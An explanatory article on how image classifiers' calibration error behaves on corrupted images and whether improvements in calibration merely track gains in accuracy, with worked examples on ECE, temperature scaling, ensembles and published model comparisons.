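# Whether calibration gains on corrupted images merely follow accuracy gains

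## What is calibration error, and what happens to it when images are corrupted?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and toad. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters whenever people act on the confidence. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a clinic that sends low-confidence images to a physician for review. If the classifier is often confident when it is wrong, the physician never sees those errors.

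Classifiers lose both accuracy and calibration on blurred, noisy or badly lit images. Some training methods recover part of both, such as data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its training images. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) presents one such technique as improving both robustness and uncertainty estimates. These may not be two separate improvements. When an overconfident classifier becomes more accurate, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks, so its calibration error may fall even if the training method did not change its confidence.

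### Measuring calibration error

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains calibration with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days. If it rains on seven of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If it rains on only four, the forecasts were overconfident by 30 percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. In an example from Pavlovic, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model predicts "cat" for every picture with confidence 0.7. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but it can't distinguish cats from anything else. A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a 5-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs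 in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate but much worse calibrated.

In symbols, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, the probability that a prediction with confidence *p* is correct equals *p*. No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly one value of *p* to check this directly. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy in that bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference, with each bin weighted by its size:

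$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| the number of predictions in bin *m*. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for AugMix, squares the differences before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that large differences weigh more:

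$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

An invented set of 100 predictions in three bins shows how the two work.

| Predictions in bin | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.16 |

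The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0256, which is about 0.128. The confidence gap is a simpler measure, equal to mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. Mean confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.69, so the gap is 0.10. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the lowest bin is slightly underconfident, which cancels part of the other bins' overconfidence in the gap but not in the ECE.

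A related measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it equals the squared RMS calibration error plus a term called refinement, which is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the confidence levels. In the table, these terms are about 0.016 and 0.202, if every prediction in a bin is given the bin's mean confidence. Most of this Brier score therefore comes from the classifier's limited ability to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones, rather than from miscalibration.

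Published estimates of calibration error depend somewhat on how predictions are grouped into bins, and this choice can bias them. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas the AugMix calculation uses bins of 100 predictions each.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier's confidence can change without changing any of its predictions. A network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax is applied. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With *T* = 2, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Confidence drops by 16 percentage points, but the order of the classes stays the same, so the prediction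 and the accuracy don't change.

The person applying the method fits *T* on labelled images held back from training, choosing the value that makes the correct labels most probable. This simple correction works well on clean images. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9%. But they assumed that the images used to fit *T* and the test images came from the same source, and corrupting the test images breaks that assumption.

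### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the test sets that most of this research uses. They took the ordinary ImageNet validation images and applied 15 kinds of damage by algorithm:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
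- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 kinds of corruption comes in five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the test set, together called ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the CIFAR test images. Clean images count as severity 0. Corrupted images keep their original labels, so accuracy and calibration error can be computed as before. Networks are not supposed to train on these 15 corruptions, since the aim is to measure how they behave on corruptions absent from training. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four additional kinds, including Gaussian blur, for tuning and validation.

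Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results raised a similar question about whether gains in robustness merely follow gains in accuracy. Between AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and the later ResNet-50, error on corrupted images, standardised against AlexNet's, fell by almost a quarter. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean images, and its performance declined slightly more than AlexNet's from clean to corrupted images (105% of AlexNet's decline). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy mostly explained the apparent gain in robustness.

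### What corruption does to calibration

The first large comparison of calibration on corrupted images came from Google. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested an ordinary network against several methods that are meant to give better probabilities:

- temperature scaling, with *T* fitted on clean images
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at prediction time and averages the output of many such runs
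- ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights instead of a single value
- cheaper versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer

The CIFAR-10 network had 20 layers and the ImageNet network had 50. Each was tested on 16 kinds of corruption (one more than the standard set) at five intensities, for a total of 80 combinations. With every method, accuracy fell and ECE rose as the corruption became stronger. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted test sets. A quarter of the test sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

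| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles had the lowest calibration error overall, although dropout had a slightly lower median on CIFAR-10. Their advantage was clearest at the upper quartile, where the harsher corruptions are. Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. An ensemble of ten networks has ten times the capacity of one, so Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size alone explained the results by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption.

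Temperature scaling still improved calibration on corrupted images, but it left much more error than on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it removed 61% of the ordinary network's median ECE but only 38% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet it removed 29% and 21%, respectively. The absolute reduction did not shrink, but the remaining ECE at the upper quartile on CIFAR-10 was 0.180, compared with the 0.01 or less that Guo and colleagues reached on clean CIFAR-10 images. This is probably because *T* is a constant. Its value suits the few points of overconfidence found on clean images, and it stays the same when accuracy collapses. In a test outside vision, on predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

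Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100-C temperature scaling often still improves on the uncorrected network, but works much less well under severe corruption, especially noise. The evidence on ensembles is more mixed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied real changes, such as a new hospital scanner, and found that ensembles were still among the most effective remedies. It also cites earlier work in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), an ensemble of large pretrained networks kept its ECE at about 1–2% on ImageNet-C, while the ECE of a single one rose from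 4% to 10%. An ensemble of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 had an ECE above 16% on the corrupted images.

Ovadia and colleagues showed accuracy only in charts. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, followed their protocol with an 18-layer network and reported figures for both accuracy and ECE. From clean CIFAR-10 to severity 5, a single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 55.8%, and its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.323. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 97.5% on clean images and 88% on corrupted ones. Its confidence therefore fell by roughly 9 points while its accuracy fell by 38. Most of the calibration error on corrupted images comes from this mismatch.

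### Three versions of the question

"Calibration gains follow accuracy gains" can mean at least three things.

The claim that calibration gains merely follow accuracy gains can mean that, across many classifiers, the more accurate ones tend to have lower calibration error on corrupted images. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found such a correlation on shifted data. On that basis, they suggested that optimizing for accuracy may also improve calibration.

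It can also be a claim about arithmetic. Calibration error is a difference between confidence and accuracy, so if confidence stays fixed, a change in accuracy must change the error. Suppose the classifier in the three-bin table gets 45 of its 50 most confident predictions right instead of 40. That bin's difference shrinks from 0.16 to 0.06, and the ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.07, although no confidence value changes. The ECE falls because the bin is overconfident. One extra correct prediction in the lowest bin, which is underconfident, would instead raise the ECE from 0.12 to 0.13.

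Finally, the claim can be that a particular training method raises accuracy and leaves confidence unchanged. Only in this version is the calibration gain purely a by-product of the accuracy gain. It can be tested against the accuracy-only prediction, which is the calibration error to expect if the method had changed only accuracy. The ensemble of Zamyatin and colleagues had a much lower error than this prediction. At severity 5 it was 1.7 points more accurate than the single network, so accuracy alone should have lowered the ECE from 0.323 to about 0.306 (again assuming overconfidence throughout). The measured ECE was 0.206, so the ensemble must also have been less confident, and its probabilities were indeed much more spread out over the classes. Dropout was about as accurate as the ensemble (57.8% against 57.5%) but had a higher ECE of 0.251.

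Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The arithmetic holds for every classifier, including those in which accuracy and calibration move in opposite directions, so it does not guarantee a correlation across models. When Guo and colleagues made networks deeper and wider, for example, classification error could fall while ECE rose, because confidence grew faster than accuracy. A correlation would not show that confidence stayed fixed either. More accurate models might also be less confident on corrupted images, or some feature of their architecture might improve accuracy and calibration separately. Evidence that one augmentation method does not change confidence would also reveal little about ensembles or other augmentation methods.

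The correlation between performance loss and calibration loss under corruption varies with the models and images compared. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image models, loss of discrimination (the ability to rank images of different classes correctly) had a correlation of 0.63 with loss of calibration, so a linear relationship between the two accounts for about 40% of the variation in either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of 16 satellite-image models, the ranking by calibration also depended on the type of corruption. The model with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under simulated cloud ranked in the middle under motion blur.

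## How much does calibration error fall when only accuracy rises?

The correlation between accuracy and calibration varies across sets of models, but the arithmetic connecting them is the same for every classifier. The ECE is at least as large as the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and equals it if the classifier is overconfident in every bin.

### The confidence gap as a lower bound

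Let *d*ₘ be confidence minus accuracy in bin *m*, and *w*ₘ the share of predictions in that bin. The confidence gap is the weighted average of these differences. Positive and negative ones can cancel in the gap but not in the ECE, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m w_m\,|d_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m\,d_m\Bigr| = |\bar{c} - a|$$

where *c̄* is mean confidence and *a* is accuracy. The two sides are equal if every bin errs in the same direction. Otherwise the ECE exceeds the absolute gap by twice the part that cancels. In the three-bin example above, that part is 0.01, which accounts for the difference of 0.02 between the ECE and the gap.

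Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the confidence gap and hide a large calibration error. Suppose a classifier makes half its predictions with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and gets 70% of each half right. Its average confidence is also 70%, so its confidence gap is zero, but its ECE is 20 percentage points. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) call agreement between average probabilities and average outcomes "global balance" and point out that it is a weaker condition than calibration.

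Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove the same lower bound in another form. They multiply a classifier's mean confidence on its wrong predictions by its error rate, and its mean shortfall from 100% confidence on its correct predictions by its accuracy. The ECE is at least the absolute difference between these two products, which equals the absolute confidence gap. Their theorem also covers the RMS calibration error, which is never smaller than the ECE. The squared RMS error equals the squared gap plus the variance across bins of the difference between confidence and accuracy, so the RMS error equals the absolute gap only if every bin is off by the same amount in the same direction.

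The bound turns into an exact rule for overconfident classifiers. If every bin is overconfident both before and after a change in training, then

$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE} = \Delta\bar{c} - \Delta a$$

where Δ means the change in each quantity. It does not matter which predictions moved from one bin to another. If accuracy rises by five points and the ECE falls by five, mean confidence has not changed. If the ECE falls by eight, mean confidence has dropped by three.

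The same rule explains how the larger networks of Guo and colleagues could be both more accurate and worse calibrated. Wenger and colleagues saw this happen within a single training run. As their small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, its test accuracy kept improving, but its ECE started to rise after 20 passes through the training images.

### Two accuracy-only predictions

A prediction based only on accuracy assumes that confidence doesn't change, which can mean two things. The simpler is that mean confidence stays fixed. Each one-point gain in accuracy then lowers ECE by one point, as long as every bin remains overconfident. For example, a classifier with 70% accuracy and 84% mean confidence has an ECE of 14 points. If accuracy rises to 80% and mean confidence stays at 84%, the ECE falls to 4 points.

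This would happen if the newly correct predictions kept the confidence they had when they were wrong. But classifiers are usually more confident when they are right. A network that learns to recognise blurred frogs will probably also become more confident about them. The alternative is to hold confidence fixed separately for correct predictions, with mean *m*₁, and wrong ones, with mean *m*₀, an assumption that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, state for language models. Mean confidence is then *a* *m*₁ + (1 − *a*) *m*₀, and subtracting accuracy gives the gap:

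$$\text{gap} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0 - a = m_0 - a\,(1 - m_1 + m_0)$$

Each point of accuracy now removes 1 − (*m*₁ − *m*₀) points of the gap. If a classifier is equally confident when right and when wrong, that is a full point, the same as when mean confidence is fixed. The more its confidence when right exceeds its confidence when wrong, the less a gain in accuracy reduces the gap.

Take *m*₁ = 0.9 and *m*₀ = 0.7. Each point of accuracy removes 0.8 points:

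- At 70% accuracy, the gap is 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14, or 14 points.
- At 80% accuracy, the gap is 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.06, or 6 points.

The gap falls by 8 points instead of 10 because mean confidence rises from 84% to 86%. Mean confidence rises because a tenth of the predictions move from the wrong group, where confidence averages 70%, to the correct group, where it averages 90%.

The choice of assumption can therefore change the conclusion about a training method. Suppose a method raises this classifier's accuracy to 80% and its measured ECE is 6 points. That is above the fixed-mean prediction of 4 points, so by that comparison the method made the classifier more confident, but it equals the other prediction of 6 points, by which the method only made the classifier more accurate. Both descriptions are correct, because overall confidence rose while confidence within each group did not.

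Both predictions concern the gap, and they carry over to the ECE only while every bin is overconfident. Knowing the averages *m*₁ and *m*₀ is not enough to establish this. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that the ECE also has an upper bound, the average absolute difference between each prediction's confidence and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For the classifier above, the two bounds place the ECE between 14 and 28 points at 70% accuracy, and between 6 and 22 points at 80%.

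A more detailed version of the example shows where the formula stops working. Suppose the classifier makes 1,000 predictions and uses only two confidence levels, 60% and 100%. Three quarters of its correct predictions have 100% confidence, and three quarters of its wrong ones have 60%. Average confidence is therefore still 0.9 for correct predictions and 0.7 for wrong ones. If these proportions stay fixed as accuracy rises, the results are as follows.

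| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | +14 | 14 |
| 80% | 86% | +6 | 6 |
| 85% | 87% | +2 | 5.5 |
| 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 88% | −2 | 7 |

Up to 80% accuracy, the classifier is overconfident at both confidence levels, so the ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The RMS calibration error falls by almost the same amount, from 14.1 to 6.4 points. At 90% accuracy, the classifier makes 300 predictions with 60% confidence and gets 225 right, so it is underconfident by 15 points at that level and still slightly overconfident at the other. The ECE reaches its minimum of about 4.5 points near 82% accuracy and then rises, although the classifier remains overconfident on average until accuracy reaches 87.5%.

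### When higher accuracy raises calibration error

For a classifier that is underconfident in every bin, the ECE is accuracy minus mean confidence, so a gain in accuracy alone increases it. Such a classifier with 80% accuracy and 70% mean confidence has an ECE of 10 points. If accuracy rises to 85% and mean confidence stays fixed, the ECE rises to 15 points. The ECE still rises, but by less, if confidence is instead held fixed separately for correct and wrong predictions. With a mean confidence of *m*₁ = 0.72 on correct predictions and *m*₀ = 0.62 on wrong ones, it rises to 14.5 points.

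Some widely used networks are underconfident. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested a popular vision transformer on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 85.14% and its ECE was 9.42 points. Temperature scaling raised its confidence and reduced the ECE to 2.59 points, which indicates that the network had mostly been underconfident. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 75.7%, and one more point of accuracy with confidence unchanged would have raised its ECE to 10.42 points.

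On corrupted images, a classifier's calibration can improve as its accuracy falls if it starts out underconfident. Minderer and colleagues found this in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of networks that were underconfident on clean images. Corruption generally pushes networks towards overconfidence, so it could offset this underconfidence and lower their ECE at higher severities. After temperature scaling on clean images removed the initial underconfidence, their ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other families. A training method that restored some of the lost accuracy without changing confidence could therefore worsen such a network's calibration wherever it was still underconfident.

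### Good calibration does not require high accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on accuracy, but even a classifier that guesses at random can be perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, such a classifier is right 10% of the time, and its ECE is zero if it always reports 10% confidence. If its accuracy rose to 30% and its confidence did not change, its ECE would rise to 20 percentage points.

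Calibration error can also change a great deal while accuracy stays the same, as it does under temperature scaling. Chidambaram and Ge measured a vision transformer's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. The predicted classes did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%, but the ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 points. This was far lower than temperature scaling achieved, although the new confidence was useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

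Predicting calibration error from accuracy alone therefore requires an assumption about how confidence behaves. The prediction does not limit how well calibrated a classifier can be at a given accuracy.

### What accuracy does to the Brier score

The Brier score penalises useless confidence as well as miscalibration. Consider the predictions that a classifier makes with confidence *c*, and let *q* be the share of them that are correct. A correct prediction has a squared error of (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one has *c*². Their average is

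$$q\,(1-c)^2 + (1-q)\,c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q\,(1-q)$$

Averaged over all confidence levels, the first term is the calibration part of the Brier score and the second is refinement. The calibration part equals the squared RMS calibration error when each bin holds a single confidence level. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) explains that refinement is small when the accuracy at each confidence level is close to 0 or 1, so it penalises a calibrated classifier that cannot discriminate.

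The classifier with two confidence levels shows how a gain in accuracy affects each part.

| Accuracy | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.020 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
| 80% | 0.004 | 0.132 | 0.136 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.088 |

Higher accuracy mainly lowers the refinement part of the Brier score. As accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, refinement accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the score, although the calibration part shrinks by a larger percentage. From 80% to 90%, the calibration part grows, and the score falls only because refinement falls by more. A lower Brier score after a gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better calibration.

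This pattern depends on fairly high accuracy. Refinement equals *a*(1 − *a*) minus the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, and *a*(1 − *a*) is largest at 50% accuracy. On severely corrupted images, a classifier's accuracy might rise from 30% to 40%, which raises *a*(1 − *a*) from 0.21 to 0.24, so its Brier score could get worse. Chidambaram and Ge describe the extreme case, a classifier that is always wrong but has very low confidence. With 1,000 classes and a confidence of 0.2%, its Brier score would be 0.000004, close to the perfect score of 0.

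They therefore recommend computing the Brier score from the probabilities of all classes, not only the predicted one. The always-wrong classifier then scores close to 1 because it gives the true class almost no probability. This version also splits into calibration and refinement, but its starting level of uncertainty depends only on how common each class is, so that level is the same for every classifier on a given test set.

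*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) splits the Brier score, class by class, into calibration and refinement to re-examine a recalibration method called histogram binning. The method sorts the probabilities for each class into bins and replaces them with the observed frequency of that class in each bin, which can change the predicted class. Averaged over seven networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. The calibration part (multiplied by 100) improved from 0.063 to 0.009, but refinement worsened from 0.718 to 1.823, and the total Brier score more than doubled. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, while the calibration part again improved. The large changes in accuracy showed up almost entirely in refinement.

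Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that recalibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities after training, can reduce only the calibration part, because it adds no information about the images. It can also make refinement worse by discarding information. In the vision transformer experiment, temperature scaling lowered the all-class Brier score from 0.227 to 0.220. Using one confidence for every prediction raised the score to 0.275, even though this gave the lowest ECE.

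## Are more accurate models better calibrated on corrupted images?

The main evidence that more accurate models are better calibrated comes from a 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues, who found that accuracy and calibration were correlated on shifted images. Higher accuracy doesn't by itself imply better calibration, because confidence also differs from model to model. The study predates current image models, so its results may not hold for them.

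### The comparison of 180 models

Minderer and colleagues released measurements for 180 models from 16 families. A family is a group of networks that share a design and training method but usually differ in size. The measurements cover 79 test sets: the clean ImageNet images, the 75 corrupted versions in ImageNet-C, and three sets of other photographs and artwork. The main analysis uses 28 models from eight families:

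- AlexNet, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters
- BiT, a group of ResNets (a later convolutional design) pretrained on large labelled collections
- ResNeXt-WSL, a related design pretrained on billions of social media images with their hashtags
- SimCLR, a group of ResNets pretrained without labels
- EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the underconfident family mentioned earlier
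- ViT, the vision transformers, which use a design first developed for language
- MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of transformers
- CLIP, pretrained on images and text, which classifies ImageNet pictures without training on them

They computed the ECE with 100 bins that each held the same number of predictions. They used 10,000 of the 50,000 clean test images to fit the temperature and the other 40,000 to measure calibration, which leaves 400 predictions per bin. They also left out the corrupted copies of the 10,000 fitting images. They reported the main results before and after temperature scaling, and some further analyses only after it.

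On clean images, the MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT models were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet. But within most model families, larger models were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated after temperature scaling.

In other comparisons on clean images, accuracy also improved without better calibration. When the pretraining set for a 50-layer BiT model grew from 1.3 million to 12.8 million and then 300 million images, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed almost the same (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185), although more pretraining data consistently raised accuracy. Longer pretraining of a 101-layer model reduced its classification error from 23.2% to 17.6%, but its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

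Temperature scaling partly explains why higher accuracy improved calibration so little here. It adjusts each model's confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, which leaves little overall overconfidence for higher accuracy to remove. On corrupted images, the adjusted confidence no longer matches the model's accuracy.

### Larger models on corrupted images

On ImageNet-C, classification error and ECE generally rose together as corruption became stronger. With or without temperature scaling, the MLP-Mixer and ViT models had the slowest rise in ECE.

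Strong corruption also reversed the effect of size, so that in most families the larger models had lower ECE, especially after temperature scaling. This is the study's best evidence that more accurate models are better calibrated on corrupted images, because it compares different models at the same severity. It does not show that accuracy was the cause, since the larger models differ from the smaller ones in other ways too. The differences in ECE were much smaller than the differences in classification error, at least in the three families that Minderer and colleagues examined most closely.

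### The power laws

Minderer and colleagues also described the relationship between the two errors with a curve for each family:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = a\,x^{k}$$

Here *x* is the classification error as a fraction, and *a* and *k* are fitted numbers. If *k* is 1, the ECE is proportional to the classification error. If *k* is larger, the ECE rises slowly at first and faster as the classification error grows. Each point used to fit a curve is one model's result on one corrupted test set, after temperature scaling on clean images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from *a* and *k*.

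| Family | *a* | *k* | ECE at 50% error (points) | ECE at 80% error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.07 | 1.12 | 3 | 5 |
| ViT | 0.09 | 0.98 | 5 | 7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.10 | 1.09 | 5 | 8 |
| SimCLR | 0.09 | 0.79 | 5 | 8 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | 0.19 | 1.03 | 9 | 15 |
| BiT | 0.23 | 1.31 | 9 | 17 |
| AlexNet | 0.13 | 3.24 | 1 | 6 |

The curves are much flatter than they would be if only accuracy changed. If mean confidence stayed fixed while classification error rose from 50% to 80%, an overconfident model's ECE would rise by 30 points, but on these curves it rises by only 2 to 8. If the models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence must have fallen by 22 to 28 points as their accuracy fell by 30. In contrast, the confidence of Zamyatin and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network fell only about a quarter as far as its accuracy.

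As accuracy fell in these families, confidence fell by most of the same amount, and the ECE reflects the remaining gap. The correlation therefore differs from the one that fixed confidence would produce.

### Harder images raise both errors

The suggestion that optimizing for accuracy may also improve calibration concerns changes to the model, but most of the variation behind the power laws comes from changes to the images. The curves pool 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, and severe corruption tends to raise both classification error and calibration error for any model.

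The study lists only one AlexNet model, so all the points on its curve come from the same network with the same weights. Its classification and calibration errors are strongly related, but this doesn't show what would happen if someone improved the network. The ViT curve has up to 375 points across 75 corrupted test sets, but they come from only five models.

Pooling can even hide the opposite relationship. In this invented example, model B is both more accurate and worse calibrated than model A at every severity.

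| Corruption | Model A, error | Model A, ECE | Model B, error | Model B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 2 points | 17% | 3 points |
| Medium | 40% | 6 points | 37% | 7 points |
| Strong | 60% | 10 points | 57% | 11 points |

Across all six results, classification error and ECE have a correlation of 0.97, so lower error goes with better calibration in the pooled data. This relationship reverses at every severity, an example of Simpson's paradox: model B has lower classification error than model A, but its ECE is one point higher.

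The real data are less misleading than this example, because larger models did tend to be better calibrated under strong corruption. But a strong pooled correlation or a close power-law fit is poor evidence of how much a gain in accuracy would improve calibration. Comparing models on the same corruption at the same severity is more informative.

### Families differ at the same accuracy

In the fitted curves, model families with the same classification error can differ substantially in ECE, so accuracy alone does not determine calibration. At 50% error, the BiT curve has about twice the ECE of the ViT curve. Statistical uncertainty is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for *a* is 0.20 to 0.25 for BiT and 0.08 to 0.10 for ViT, and their values of *k* make little difference at this error rate. The curve for AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate network in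 the group, has the lowest ECE at 50% error.

These comparisons match models on classification error but not on the images they classify. AlexNet reaches 50% error on mildly corrupted images, whereas a large vision transformer reaches it only on badly corrupted ones. But the differences between families also appear on clean images, where every model sees the same pictures. Minderer and colleagues found that ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models at any given accuracy, and that changing a BiT model's size or pretraining it on more data did not move it onto the ViT trend. They suggest that architecture matters, particularly whether a network uses convolutions. This remains a hypothesis because the families also differ in training.

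### Noise as a common cause

Classification error and calibration error would be somewhat correlated even if neither influenced the other. Minderer and colleagues point out that random noise in a model's confidence scores would increase both. Noise sometimes lifts a wrong class above the right one, which lowers accuracy. The top-scoring class is also more likely to be one whose score the noise has raised, so the model tends to be overconfident.

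A model with less noisy scores would then be both more accurate and better calibrated. In that case accuracy would be a useful sign of calibration, but raising accuracy in another way might not improve calibration. Bias in the ECE estimates could also contribute to the correlation, since that bias depends on accuracy.

### Is accuracy or calibration worth more?

Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of models in which one was more accurate and the other was better calibrated, in a setting like the clinic described earlier. The user can accept a prediction and risk an error, or reject it and take a smaller, fixed loss, such as a physician's time. The user rejects the predictions with the lowest confidence.

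The more accurate model was usually the better choice, even though it was less well calibrated. In one pair of BiT models, the larger had a classification error 8 points lower and an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.9 points higher. It was the better choice as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of predictions. In a more even comparison, a ResNeXt-WSL model had a classification error 3 points lower than a ViT model's and an ECE 3 points higher. The more accurate model was again the better choice in most practical settings. These tests used clean ImageNet images and a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions, but no corrupted photographs.

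The design of the analysis also favours accuracy. The analysis compares costs at a given rejection rate, so they depend on how well confidence ranks the predictions and hardly at all on whether the confidence values are right. If a model's confidence were 10 points too high on every image, the user would still reject the same images.

Calibration matters more when the user relies on the confidence values. Suppose an error carries a loss of 10 and a rejection a loss of 1. Accepting a prediction is then worthwhile only if it is at least 90% likely to be correct. If an overconfident model assigns 95% confidence to predictions that are correct only 80% of the time, the user will accept them at an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the loss from rejecting them. Corruption produces this kind of overconfidence, so the finding that accuracy matters more may not carry over to corrupted images.

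### Ensembles and equally good single networks

The families in this comparison differ in many ways. Ensembles offer a narrower test, because an ensemble and its members share an architecture and a training method. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were both more accurate and better calibrated than single networks on corrupted images. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a better single network could match an ensemble.

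They collected 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, trained more of their own, and combined networks into ensembles of four. They then plotted each classifier's performance on shifted images against its performance on ordinary ones. On accuracy, ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, so they showed no special advantage under shift beyond what their accuracy on ordinary images predicts.

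Ensembles showed no clear advantage in calibration either. On shifted images, they had about the same RMS calibration error as single networks that were equally well calibrated on ordinary images. The tests included four ImageNet-C corruptions (brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise) at severities 1, 3 and 5. Under the strongest corruption, single networks no longer followed a clear trend, but their results still overlapped heavily with those of the ensembles. One exception was ECE on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs, where ensembles did somewhat better than single networks.

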